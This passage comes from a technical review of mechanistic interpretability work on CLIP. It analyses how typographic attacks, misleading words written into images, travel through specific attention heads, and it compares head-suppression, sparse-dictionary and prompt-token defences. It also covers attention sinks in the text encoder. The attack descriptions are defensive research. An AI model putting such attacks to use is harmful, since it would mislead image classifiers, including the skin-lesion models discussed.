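2. Remove the highest-ranked remaining head, along with those already in the circuit, and measure accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures with added words.
3. If accuracy on the pictures with words does not improve, put the head back and skip it. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If it improves, but accuracy on ordinary pictures is now at least one percentage point below the intact model's, stop without adding the head.
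5. Otherwise, add the head to the circuit and return to step 2.

Suppose the intact model scores 80.0% on ordinary pictures and 50.0% on pictures with words (invented values). Removing the first head gives 79.9% and 54.0%, so the search adds that head to the circuit. Removing the second as well gives 79.8% and 53.8%, which is worse on pictures with words, so the search skips the second head. Removing the first and third gives 78.9% and 57.0%. Accuracy on pictures with words has improved again, but accuracy on ordinary pictures is now 1.1 points below the intact model's, so the search ends with one head in the circuit.

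"Removing" a head means setting what it writes to the class token to zero, though it still writes to the patch tokens. The one-point limit offers some protection against the side effects of zero ablation, since generally disrupting later layers should also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The resulting circuits contain 8 heads in ViT-B, 29 in ViT-L, 24 in ViT-H, 29 in ViT-G and 26 in ViT-bigG, or 4.5% to 10.1% of each model's heads according to the paper. The highest share, for ViT-L, assumes 288 heads, or 12 per layer, but ViT-L/14 has 384, so the correct share is 7.6%. The totals for the larger models also equal 12 heads per layer. If only the table is wrong, the circuits are sparser than reported. If the search covered only 12 heads per layer, it may have missed some word-reading heads.

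### Shifting attention to the class token

Head 5 of layer 6 has the highest score in ViT-B. Hufe and colleagues measured the total attention from the class token to the image patches in this head and found that it was higher for pictures with added words. Pictures without added words fell into two clusters. In the cluster with more patch attention, they found watermarks and copyright tags, so the head had been responding to writing that was already in the pictures.

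This one number distinguishes the two sets of pictures fairly well. In pairs with one picture from each set, the picture with the added word had the higher value 88.7% of the time. This underestimates how well the head detects writing, because watermarks count as errors.

The researchers suggest that the head uses the class token as an attention sink. Most of its attention stays on the class token unless the image contains text, in which case the attention moves to the patches.

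To test whether this movement carries the attack, they set it by hand in the circuit's heads. Let α be the weight that the class token gives to itself, and A* the list of its weights on the patches. The new attention pattern is

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\,\alpha,\;\; A^{*}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\,\right]$$

where ‖A*‖ is the sum of the patch weights, so the new weights again add up to one. If a head gives 0.6 to the class token and 0.1 and 0.3 to two patches, setting α to 0.8 changes the patch weights to 0.05 and 0.15. Setting it to 0.4 changes them to 0.15 and 0.45. The second patch always gets three times as much as the first.

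Hufe and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the probabilities of the written label and the object's label. The attacks lost their effect as α rose. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, which contradicts the formula. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) later used the same formula with α set to 1 as its full defence.

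The result in the second direction is especially useful. Suppressing a head could improve accuracy through a lucky side effect of disturbing the network, but that would not easily explain why increasing the same heads' attention to the patches makes the written word more influential.

### Gains and losses

The table shows the effect of removing each circuit. "Blurred" refers to a defence that leaves CLIP intact and instead uses a text-detection program to find the text, then blurs it before the image enters the encoder. In the word-recognition test, the model is given a cropped photograph of a single word and has to choose that word from a short list.

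| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-G | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 8 | 29 | 24 | 29 | 26 |
| Ordinary pictures, intact model (%) | 74.4 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary pictures, circuit removed (%) | 75.0 | 79.5 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 84.7 |
| Added words, intact model (%) | 46.9 | 51.9 | 54.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Added words, circuit removed (%) | **66.8** | **72.2** | **75.3** | **68.8** | **78.6** |
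| Added words, blurred (%) | 68.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Change in word recognition (points) | −30.5 | −30.3 | −12.2 | −13.7 | −20.4 |

Adding words to the pictures lowered accuracy by 23 to 37 points. Removing the circuit raised accuracy on these pictures by 17 to 22 points, with no clear trend by model size. This recovered 60% of the loss in ViT-G and 72 to 73% in the other four models. Some of the remaining loss may have nothing to do with reading, because the words also cover part of the object.

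Accuracy also improved by up to 31 points on three sets of photographs with handwritten notes, including the 180 pictures from 2022. This suggests that the circuits aren't specific to the computer-generated text on ImageNet-100 pictures used in the search. Accuracy on ordinary photographs of food and aircraft mostly fell by less than one point. ViT-L lost the most, 1.2 points on food and 1.7 on aircraft.

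On this test, blurring the text is a better defence than removing the heads for every model size, by under two points for ViT-B and almost eleven for ViT-G. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas removing the heads is a single change to the model that adds no processing afterwards. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is stronger but argue that their method also shows where the vulnerability comes from.

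They also compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which adds a trained token to the captions. For ViT-B, finding the circuit took 64 minutes, against 243 for Defense-Prefix, but for ViT-L the two methods took equally long. On the 180 handwritten attacks, Defense-Prefix did better with ViT-L, scoring 82.8% against 65.0% for their method.

The drop in word recognition is expected, since the circuit is meant to contain the heads that read words. But every model kept some of this ability. Word recognition fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in ViT-B, but only from 63.5% to 51.3% in ViT-H. Some word information must therefore reach the embedding through other heads, particularly in the larger models. Perhaps these heads are enough to recognize a word that fills the whole image but have less influence when the image also shows an object.

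The attacks also work on a medical model, WhyLesionCLIP, which is a version of ViT-L for photographs of skin lesions. On a melanoma dataset, misleading labels written on the pictures lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. After a circuit found with the same search was removed, accuracy was 81.4% on the altered pictures and 84.4% on unaltered ones. The defence recovered much less on HAM10k, a dataset with seven kinds of lesion. Misleading labels lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and removing the circuit raised it to 24.4%.

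The probes identified added words more accurately in WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for X-rays. X-ray images often include letters, such as an "R" marking the patient's right side, and Hufe and colleagues think this text in the training images may explain the difference. If so, a CLIP model's ability to recognize words depends partly on how much text its training images contained.

The defence stops the circuit's heads from writing to the class token, but the patch tokens still contain the words. Systems such as LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, take their input from the patch tokens, so a misleading word can still reach them.

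### Does attention to a word show what a head copies?

The typographic attention score uses only attention weights, and Liu and colleagues object that *Dyslexify* "does not verify what the attended tokens encode". A word could receive a large weight and still contribute little to the head's output, like the separator token that Kobayashi and colleagues studied in BERT. In a numerical example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. A head with 90% of its attention on a word could therefore get most of its output from other tokens.

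The way the search selects heads for the circuit mostly answers the objection. The score only determines the order in which the search tries heads. Removing a head that attends to words but copies nothing useful from them would not improve accuracy, so the search would skip it. The drop in word recognition is further evidence that the selected heads carry the content of the words. If they had passed on some general distraction instead, there would be no obvious reason for the model to get worse at reading without them.

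The attention shift reduces the weight of all patches together, including those that show the object, so it shows that the attack travels from the patches to the class token through these heads, but not that the information comes from the patches with the word. A more specific test would move attention from the text patches alone to the other patches. One could also use Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition to add up what each head copies from the text patches and compare the result with the caption embedding of the written word. The evidence for the letter head they found in ViT-L/14 is of this second kind, since they labeled the head based on its output rather than its attention.

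Neither the removal nor the attention shift shows whether a head copies a word's spelling or its meaning, because copying either would produce a successful attack when the written word is a class name. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma built a set of word pairs to separate the two. Some pairs have similar meanings but different letters, and others have similar letters but different meanings. Running such pairs through the heads of a circuit would show whether their outputs follow spelling or meaning.

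The objection is more serious for heads outside the circuit. A head that gives a word little attention but copies a long vector from it ranks low, so the search may end before reaching it. The search may also miss a head that gets the word indirectly. By the second half of the network, some of the word's content may have moved to tokens far from the lettering. A head that copies the content from those tokens would pass on information about the word, but its attention map would highlight an empty part of the image.

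## Can word-reading heads be found without labelled attacks?

Hufe and colleagues need labelled pictures at every step of their search for word-reading heads, because they select a head only if removing it improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that unlabelled photographs can be enough. Suppressing the heads they selected restored more accuracy than earlier defences on most tests, although only one of their four variants uses no attack images. Liu, Ye and colleagues had already reached similar accuracy in July 2026, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, using random vectors instead of a trained model of the heads.

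### A defence trained on labelled attacks

The usual baseline changes the captions and leaves the image encoder alone. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained one new token that goes before the class name. If a dog wears a tag with the word "mouse", the image embedding resembles the caption "a photo of a mouse", but it matches that caption less well when the new token comes before "mouse".

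Each training example pairs a photograph with a copy that has a wrong class name written on it. One loss term rewards classifying the copy correctly when the captions contain the new token. The other, with three times the weight, penalises any change in the class probabilities for the original. In ViT-B/32, accuracy on photographs of real attacks rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 61.6% to 60.9%.

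Defense-Prefix leaves the written word in the image embedding, so it doesn't show which heads put it there. Azuma and Matsui also collected RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attack images in 100 categories. Later studies use this set as a test.

### Sparse dictionaries

Single neurons in CLIP often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse dictionary rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a much longer list, in the hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one thing. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input x:

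$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The list f is much longer than x, but most of its values are zero. Either the penalty λ or a rule that keeps only the K largest values enforces this. Training needs no labels. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the pictures on which its value is highest.

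Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoder features to counter typographic attacks. Their autoencoders turn each 768-number token of ViT-B/32 into 49,152 features. The team ran ImageNet-100 pictures through the model with and without an added word, and selected the features whose average value was clearly higher with the word. They then added features that pointed in similar directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of all features. Setting these to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

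| Accuracy on attacks (%) | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Features set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

"Disentangling" is the 2022 set of photographs with handwritten labels, and PAINT is a set of 110 similar photographs. The paper calls its result state of the art, but the features alone beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, or about one photograph. Combining the features with Defense-Prefix does better on Disentangling, presumably because the two defences act on different encoders.

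The same procedure helped much less against misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to at most 24.6%, or to 36.6% when Joseph and colleagues allowed the other groups to lose up to four points.

This method still needs attack images to choose the features. It also can't identify the responsible heads, because the autoencoder reads the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all heads and MLPs.

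### A separate encoder for each head

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output instead of reproducing its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced it to imitate the MLP layers of language models with wider layers in which few features are active. Liu and colleagues adapted it to attention. Each of the H heads in a layer gets its own encoder, which sees only that head's output x, and a joint decoder uses all the features to predict what the whole attention step adds to the residual stream, o:

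$$z_h = \sigma(W_h\,x_h + b_h), \qquad \hat o = W_{dec}\,[z_1;\ldots;z_H] + b_{dec}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert o-\hat o\rVert^2$$

Liu and colleagues trained transcoders on ImageNet photographs for the last 20% of layers in five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. In ViT-B/16, a head's output has 64 numbers, which the transcoder's encoder expands to 1,024 features. The transcoders keep only the 128 largest feature values.

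With a single encoder for all heads, one feature could respond both when a head detects a cat and when another head detects the word "cat". Such mixing does occur in a shared dictionary of the same size, where the strongest head behind a feature supplied only 10% to 14% of its energy, not much more than the 6% to 8% expected by chance. The separate encoders avoid this mixing but reconstruct less accurately, leaving 9% to 12% of the variance unexplained in ViT-B/16, compared with 7% to 9% for the shared dictionary.

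### The Clarity Score

To score a feature c, take the N pictures that activate it most, embed them with CLIP's image encoder, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings e:

$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A feature that responds to Siamese cats scores high because its pictures resemble one another. Features that respond to lettering score low, since their pictures may be a product label, a book cover and a watermarked landscape, which have little in common apart from the text. In layer 10 of ViT-B/16, two features that respond to text score 0.23 and 0.27, while two that respond to objects score 0.70 and 0.72. A head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues select every head whose score is more than one standard deviation below the mean of its layer.

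Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) designed the formula in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* to measure how easily a person could understand a component. They noted that the score is also low for abstract concepts whose example pictures look unrelated at first. Lettering fits that description, but a colour or a number of objects might too. A low score is therefore a reason to suspect that a head reads words, but not evidence that it does.

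To check the ranking, Liu and colleagues suppressed the late heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy recovered on attack images. The rank correlation between this recovery and the Clarity Score was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14, so the score is a fairly good guide in the smaller model but a rough one in the larger model.

The score is also less reliable when many pictures contain the same written word. It assumes that CLIP places pictures with different contents far apart, but CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, which is why typographic attacks work. When the researchers used a scoring set in which every picture carried one of only five words, the correlation fell to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and to zero in ViT-H/14. Embedding the same pictures with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, raised the correlations to 0.59 and 0.28. A collection with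 many copies of the same watermark could therefore make the CLIP version of the score unreliable.

### The normalised Text Attribution Score

The second score measures how much the patches with text support a feature. It requires pictures with text in known places, but no class labels. To make these pictures, Liu and colleagues shrink each photograph by a fifth along one side and print random words in the empty strip.

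Let a be the class token's attention weights, v the value vectors of the tokens and w the direction of the feature's encoder. Then g measures how well each token's content matches the feature, and b is the feature's activation before the bias. The gradient shows how b would change if the head's raw attention score s for token j went up a little:

$$g_j = v_j\cdot w, \qquad b=\sum_j a_j g_j, \qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

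The gradient is positive for tokens that match the feature better than the weighted average. Averaging the positive part over the text patches gives T_text, and averaging it over the other patches gives T_other:

$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{T_{text}}{T_{text}+T_{other}}$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the class token, 0.3 to a text patch and 0.2 to a patch of the object, and their matches are 0, 2 and 1. Then b is 0.8, the gradients for the text and object patches are 0.36 and 0.04, and the score is 0.9. If the text patch had a match of 0 and the attention weights stayed the same, b would be 0.2, the gradient for the text patch would be negative, and the score would be 0. Unlike the new score, Hufe and colleagues' attention score doesn't depend on what the head copies, so it would be 0.6 in both cases.

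The score still doesn't measure reading in the ordinary sense, because scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, a plain or blank strip gave rankings that predicted the effect of suppression about as well as real words did (correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57). The score in that model therefore partly selects heads that attend to picture borders, where the method always puts the text. In ViT-H/14, strips without text predicted the effect poorly, so the selected heads seem specific to lettering.

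A word-reading head should have a low Clarity Score and a high Text Attribution Score. The two scores are hardly related in early layers, but in the last 20% of layers they are strongly anti-correlated in all five models. The correlation was negative in each of these 29 layers. Layers within a model are not independent, and each has too few heads to be strong evidence alone, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance. The scores use different pictures and different calculations, so their agreement supports both, though they rely on the same dictionaries and could share their errors.

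### Suppressing the selected heads

Liu and colleagues apply Hufe and colleagues' attention shift at its extreme setting to every selected head, so that these heads copy nothing from the patches.

An adaptive version does this only when a head's output is unusually large for the picture at hand. It first records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the output's length on text-free photographs. For a new picture x, it suppresses the head if

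$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma} > \theta, \qquad \varphi(x) = \Big\lVert W_O\sum_j a_j v_j\Big\rVert$$

where W_O is the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream. With a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold θ of 1 (invented values), the head stays active up to a length of 2.5.

The table gives average accuracy over the five models. "Edited" refers to 5,000 ImageNet pictures in which an image generator added a wrong class name as lettering, such as on a neon sign, a billboard or in a speech balloon.

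| Accuracy (%) | Disentangling | RTA-100 | PAINT | Edited | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 67.8 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 63.7 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, as first reported | 70.7 | 68.5 | **72.2** | – | 81.0 |
| Clarity Score | **82.4** | 69.9 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Text Attribution Score | 75.8 | **70.8** | 71.6 | **76.7** | 81.1 |
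| Clarity Score, adaptive | 76.8 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Text Attribution Score, adaptive | 73.0 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

The largest gain is on Disentangling, where the Clarity Score raises accuracy from 45.6% to 82.4% and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 1.0 point. On PAINT, the originally reported version of Dyslexify still outperforms all four variants.

The results for ViT-L/14 are weaker than the averages suggest. On Disentangling, the model reached 70.0% with the Clarity Score and 64.4% with the Text Attribution Score, but 77.2% with Defense-Prefix. On PAINT, it reached 79.6% with the rerun of Dyslexify and no more than 68% with either new score. The gains are largest in ViT-H/14, which went from 39.4% to 86.2% on Disentangling with the Clarity Score.

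The Disentangling column also mixes two versions of the test. Defense-Prefix's 77.2% corresponds to 139 of 180 photographs, but the new scores' percentages fit only a set of 160. The unmodified models averaged 51.3% on 180 photographs in the July study and 45.6% here. Measured from those starting points, Defense-Prefix gained about 16 points and the Clarity Score gained 37, so the mismatch doesn't explain the Clarity Score's lead.

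### How much of this is label-free?

Of these scores, only the plain Clarity Score finds word-reading heads without labelled attacks. Its cut-off of one standard deviation is fixed in advance, and the photographs need neither labels nor added text. Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off for the Text Attribution Score using a small set of synthetic attack images. For the adaptive versions, they tried seven values of θ for each model and kept the one with the highest accuracy on half of the edited pictures, which requires knowing the right answers. The adaptive Clarity Score therefore needs labels, although they did not tune it on RTA-100, Disentangling or PAINT.

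This matters most for the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, which needs the adaptive version. Without it, suppressing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score caused a drop of 2.9 points on the half of the clean pictures used for evaluation, and 3.3 points on the full set. The abstract's figure of at most 1% holds for the average of the five models, but not for this one. The adaptive version reduced the drop to 0.4 points.

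ViT-bigG/14 also gives the weakest evidence that the Clarity Score picks the right heads. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of late heads, as large as the selected set, and suppressed them in the same way:

| Change on edited pictures (points) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score | +18.6 | +14.6 | +23.3 | +18.5 | +12.8 |
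| Random heads, average | −5.1 | −0.8 | +7.9 | +4.8 | −3.7 |
| Random heads, best of 20 | +11.8 | +11.7 | +16.5 | +16.4 | +12.6 |

The selected heads beat every random set in all five models, but only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. The random sets also damaged clean accuracy far more, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

"Clean" here means ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures, which rarely require a model to read text. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability their method removes, but Hufe and colleagues' models lost much of theirs. The adaptive version may not do much to prevent such a loss, because text makes a head's output large whether the text is misleading or useful.

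### Random directions instead of a dictionary

The July study calculates the Text Attribution Score without training anything. Instead of a dictionary's features, it uses random directions in each head's output space, 16 per dimension, and averages their scores. It then selects the heads that score well above the mean for their layer, by default by more than one standard deviation. The procedure uses 1,280 pictures with added text and takes 7.5 to 46 seconds per model.

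The paper compares this to a lottery. Suppose a head represents lettering along some direction. Most random directions mix it with other content, but a few lie close enough to give a clean signal. If one draw succeeds with probability p, the number of draws K needed for at least one success with probability P is

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For example, if p is 1%, 299 draws give a 95% chance of success. The chance is higher inside a single head than in the full residual stream, where content from all the other heads would interfere.

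This argument doesn't quite fit the method, because a head's score is the average over all the draws and not the score of the best one. For a random u, the gradient for patch j is a_j (v_j − o)·u, where o is now the head's own output. Averaged over many draws, its positive part is proportional to

$$a_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert$$

This expression is the attention weight multiplied by how much the patch's content differs from the head's overall output, and no concept appears in it. It is similar to the weight-times-length measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used in BERT. The match is only approximate because the score averages a ratio of such terms, but it offers a simpler explanation for the method's success than lucky draws. It would also explain why the results hardly depend on the random seed. In ViT-B/16, accuracy was the same to one decimal place for all four seeds.

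| Five-model average (%) | Disentangling | RTA-100 | PAINT | Edited | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Dyslexify, July rerun | 67.6 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Random directions | 78.7 | 71.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

On RTA-100 and the edited pictures, the two sets where the July and November baselines match, random directions did slightly better than the Text Attribution Score with a trained dictionary, which reached 70.8% and 76.7%. The November paper's own ablation also favours doing without the dictionary, since ranking heads by their gradients alone predicted the effect of suppression better than the dictionary-based ranking (0.65 against 0.57 in ViT-B/16). The separate encoders are worth using only for the Clarity Score, where replacing them with a shared dictionary lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16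 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14.

The cut-off matters only if it is strict. In ViT-H/14, thresholds of 0.5 and 1 standard deviations selected 24 and 15 heads and gave similar accuracy on RTA-100 (75.9% and 76.3%). A threshold of 2 standard deviations selected only 4 heads, and accuracy was 66.5%. Four heads are evidently too few to account for most of the attack's effect in that model.

Dyslexify's scores as a baseline are also unstable. The group's two reruns differ by 3.9 points on Disentangling, and for ViT-g/14 alone the score dropped from 75.6% in July to 64.4% in November. Differences of a few points between defences therefore mean little on this small test.

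The gains almost disappear in multimodal language models. These models use the patch tokens, so both studies set the selected heads' outputs to zero instead of shifting attention. In the July study, accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and by at most 0.2 points in InternVL3.5. In the November study, zeroing random heads from the same layers of Gemma 3 worked as well as zeroing the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. Zeroing the selected heads worked better only on the hardest questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166.

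### Do the methods select the same heads?

Neither study reports a head-by-head comparison with Dyslexify, and methods with similar accuracy can select different heads. In ViT-B, the selections must differ to some extent, because both later methods search only the last 20% of layers (the last two of 12), while the head with the highest attention score in Hufe and colleagues' ranking is in layer 6.

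Even so, the methods protect ViT-B/16 about equally well. On Disentangling, Dyslexify reached 83.9% in the November rerun, and the two scores reached 86.2% and 86.9%. Perhaps a written word passes through several heads in sequence, first into the class token in the middle layers and then again from the patches near the end, so interrupting different stages has a similar effect. Or the selections may overlap heavily in the last two layers, and the earlier heads may add little.

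The evidence from ViT-L/14 is just as incomplete. Liu and colleagues' two example text features both belong to L23H13. TextSpan's letter head was L22H8, and SITH matched the weights of L23H11 to individual letters. The November method searched a range that includes all three heads, but the paper doesn't say whether it selected L22H8 or L23H11. Comparing the lists of selected heads would show how far the methods agree. Suppressing only the heads on which they differ would then show whether those heads also carry the word.

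## How does the text encoder gather a caption into one vector?

The text encoder keeps only the caption information that reaches the end-of-text token. This token seems to capture most of a short caption's meaning, even though it gives much of its attention to the start token. It captures less of a longer caption's meaning, because the embedding depends more on the first words than on later ones.

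### From the words to the end-of-text token

Many names take up several tokens, and under the causal mask only the last token of a name can attend to all the others. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found that the encoder combines the name's tokens at that last token, in its first attention layer. They studied Stable Diffusion, which uses the text encoder's states at every token, not just the caption's last. When they added random noise to the word vectors of a prompt's subject, such as "Van Gogh", the image no longer matched the prompt. They then replaced one layer's output at one token with its value from a run without noise. The subject came back only when they restored the first attention layer's output at the subject's last token, whether the prompt concerned an object, style, colour or action.

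Basu and colleagues could also delete an artist's style by changing the weights of this one layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the layer stores the style, because Quantmeyer and colleagues cite work on language models in which successfully editing a layer did not mean that the layer had stored the knowledge.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested whether the final state of a single token is enough to generate a recognisable image. They encoded a full prompt, kept one token's final state, replaced all the others with states from a padding-only prompt, and generated an image. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, then judged whether the image showed what the token's word or expression referred to. In SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with a CLIP text encoder, 55% of words and expressions had no token that could produce a recognisable image by itself. In FLUX,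 which mainly uses a bidirectional text encoder called T5, the figure was 11%. When CLIP did have such a token, it was typically the last one in the word or expression, such as "square" in "Times Square".

A simple explanation is that CLIP's loss depends only on the end-of-text token, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the other tokens meaningful in the last layer. The method probably exaggerates the difference, though, because when Kaplan and colleagues isolated a word, they also replaced the prompt's end-of-text token with one from an empty prompt. A generator that relies heavily on that token then has little information about what to draw.

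### Does attention to the start token block the words?

*CLIP Tricks You* (2026) measured the start token's share of 0.68 in the last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, on prompts such as "Please segment the player wearing green cleats". Instruction words such as "please" and "segment" received 0.15, and the words that describe the object received 0.14. The start token also had the largest share in every earlier layer except the first.

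The paper's claim that this sink keeps meaning out of the end-of-text token doesn't follow from the weights. Let α be the weight on the start token, v₀ the vector a head copies from it, and βᵢ the share of the remaining weight that goes to token i. The head's output is

$$\text{output} = \alpha\, v_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_i \beta_i\, v_i$$

A larger α shrinks the words' part of the output but leaves their relative weights unchanged. At α = 0.68, the words contribute 32% as much as they would without a sink. If v₀ is a tenth as long as a typical word's vector (an invented value), the start token contributes a length of 0.068 and the words contribute up to 0.32, so most of the output still comes from the words. The length of v₀ matters as much as the attention weight in determining the start token's contribution.

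Measurements of this length come from other models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. It copies the shortest vector from the start token and the longest from an apostrophe. When there is no apostrophe, the head can add almost nothing by attending to the start token. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks among the image tokens of multimodal language models received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Removing these sinks hardly affected the models' output, except in Gemma-4, which uses what its image sinks contain.

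A sink can also cancel part of the content from meaningful tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that in the language model Llama-8B, the vectors copied from the first token, the sink, tend to point away from those copied from meaningful tokens. Setting the first token's vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 turned the weakest head outputs towards the meaningful tokens.

If the same happened in CLIP, the damage would be limited, because v₀ is identical for every caption. Suppose the words of two captions contribute (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1), and the start token adds (−0.3, 0) to both. The outputs become (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The start token has cancelled what the captions had in common but left their difference unchanged, and that difference is what matters for matching captions to pictures. The cancellation could distort the difference only if the weight α varied a lot between captions.

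The comparison between instruction words and descriptive words is also weaker than it seems, because the two figures are totals for groups of words, not averages per word, and nothing in CLIP's training marks "please segment" as unimportant. *SafeGuider* (2025) examined the same size of text encoder inside Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the end-of-text token spread its attention fairly evenly in the first six layers, then focused on words such as "man", "umbrella" and "walking" in the last six. Both findings can be true, since a head can give most of its attention to the start token and still divide the rest selectively.

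*CLIP Tricks You* attributes the sink at the start token to the token's fixed position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the causal mask makes it the only token that all the others can read. Lavoie and colleagues put padding before the start token during fine-tuning, so that it no longer came first. Retrieval fell from 93.0% to 92.1% on one test and hardly changed on another, so CLIP seems to work nearly as well with a displaced start token once it has trained with one.

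A direct test would remove v₀ from the end-of-text token's updates and measure how much retrieval suffers. Image generators offer a less direct one.

### Images from the end-of-text token alone

Kaplan and colleagues also generated images with only the end-of-text token's state intact. *Padding Tone* (2025) did the same with two other generators and scored the results with CLIP.

| Generator | Measure | Full prompt | End-of-text token only |
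|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Images that match the prompt, judged by Qwen2-VL | 73% | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP similarity of image and prompt | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP similarity of image and prompt | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The first row is the better evidence. A CLIP score compares the image with the prompt's end-of-text token, so it doesn't fall when the image lacks something that token didn't encode. Qwen2-VL doesn't have this limitation.

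The 62% figure would be very hard to explain if the start token kept meaning out of the end-of-text token. *DiT-Air* notes that open-source generators commonly use the text encoder's second-to-last layer. The images may therefore not depend on the last attention step. But the sink is already present from the second layer on, and information about the words still passed through those layers.

The result doesn't rule out some loss of information. The remaining 11 points could come from details that never reached the end-of-text token, or the generator may perform poorly on an input unlike any in its training. The prompts were also short, between 4 and 20 words.

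Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed tokens' states instead of isolating them. The overall content of the image changed when they removed the start token's state, but not when they removed any single word's state. They call the start token meaningless but indispensable, because Stable Diffusion received the same vector in that position with every prompt in training and came to depend on it regardless of what it contains.

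They also found that blocking words changed the image much more than blocking the same number of padding tokens. The end of the sequence may still matter, because the original CLIP tokenizer fills unused positions with more copies of the end symbol. A ten-token prompt leaves 66 positions with that symbol, so blocking some of them leaves many others. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), the padding states in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are nearly identical to the end-of-text token's state, which amplifies that token's influence on the image. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses an OpenCLIP encoder with a separate padding symbol, and there the two states differ.

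The padding states are imperfect copies of the first end-of-text token. *STEDiff* (2026) found that they drift away from it as the sequence goes on, and faster when the prompt is complex. CLIP's similarity score uses only that first token, so a generator that also reads the padding may get more information than CLIP does in some ways and less in others.

### Early words count for more

In longer captions, a word's position starts to matter. Lavoie and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 versions of OpenAI CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on DOCCI, a set of 5,000 photographs with detailed descriptions. They kept the first two sentences of each description, about 47 tokens, and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The added sentences contain no information about the picture, so a model that used all positions equally well should have matched captions and pictures almost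 as accurately as it did without them.

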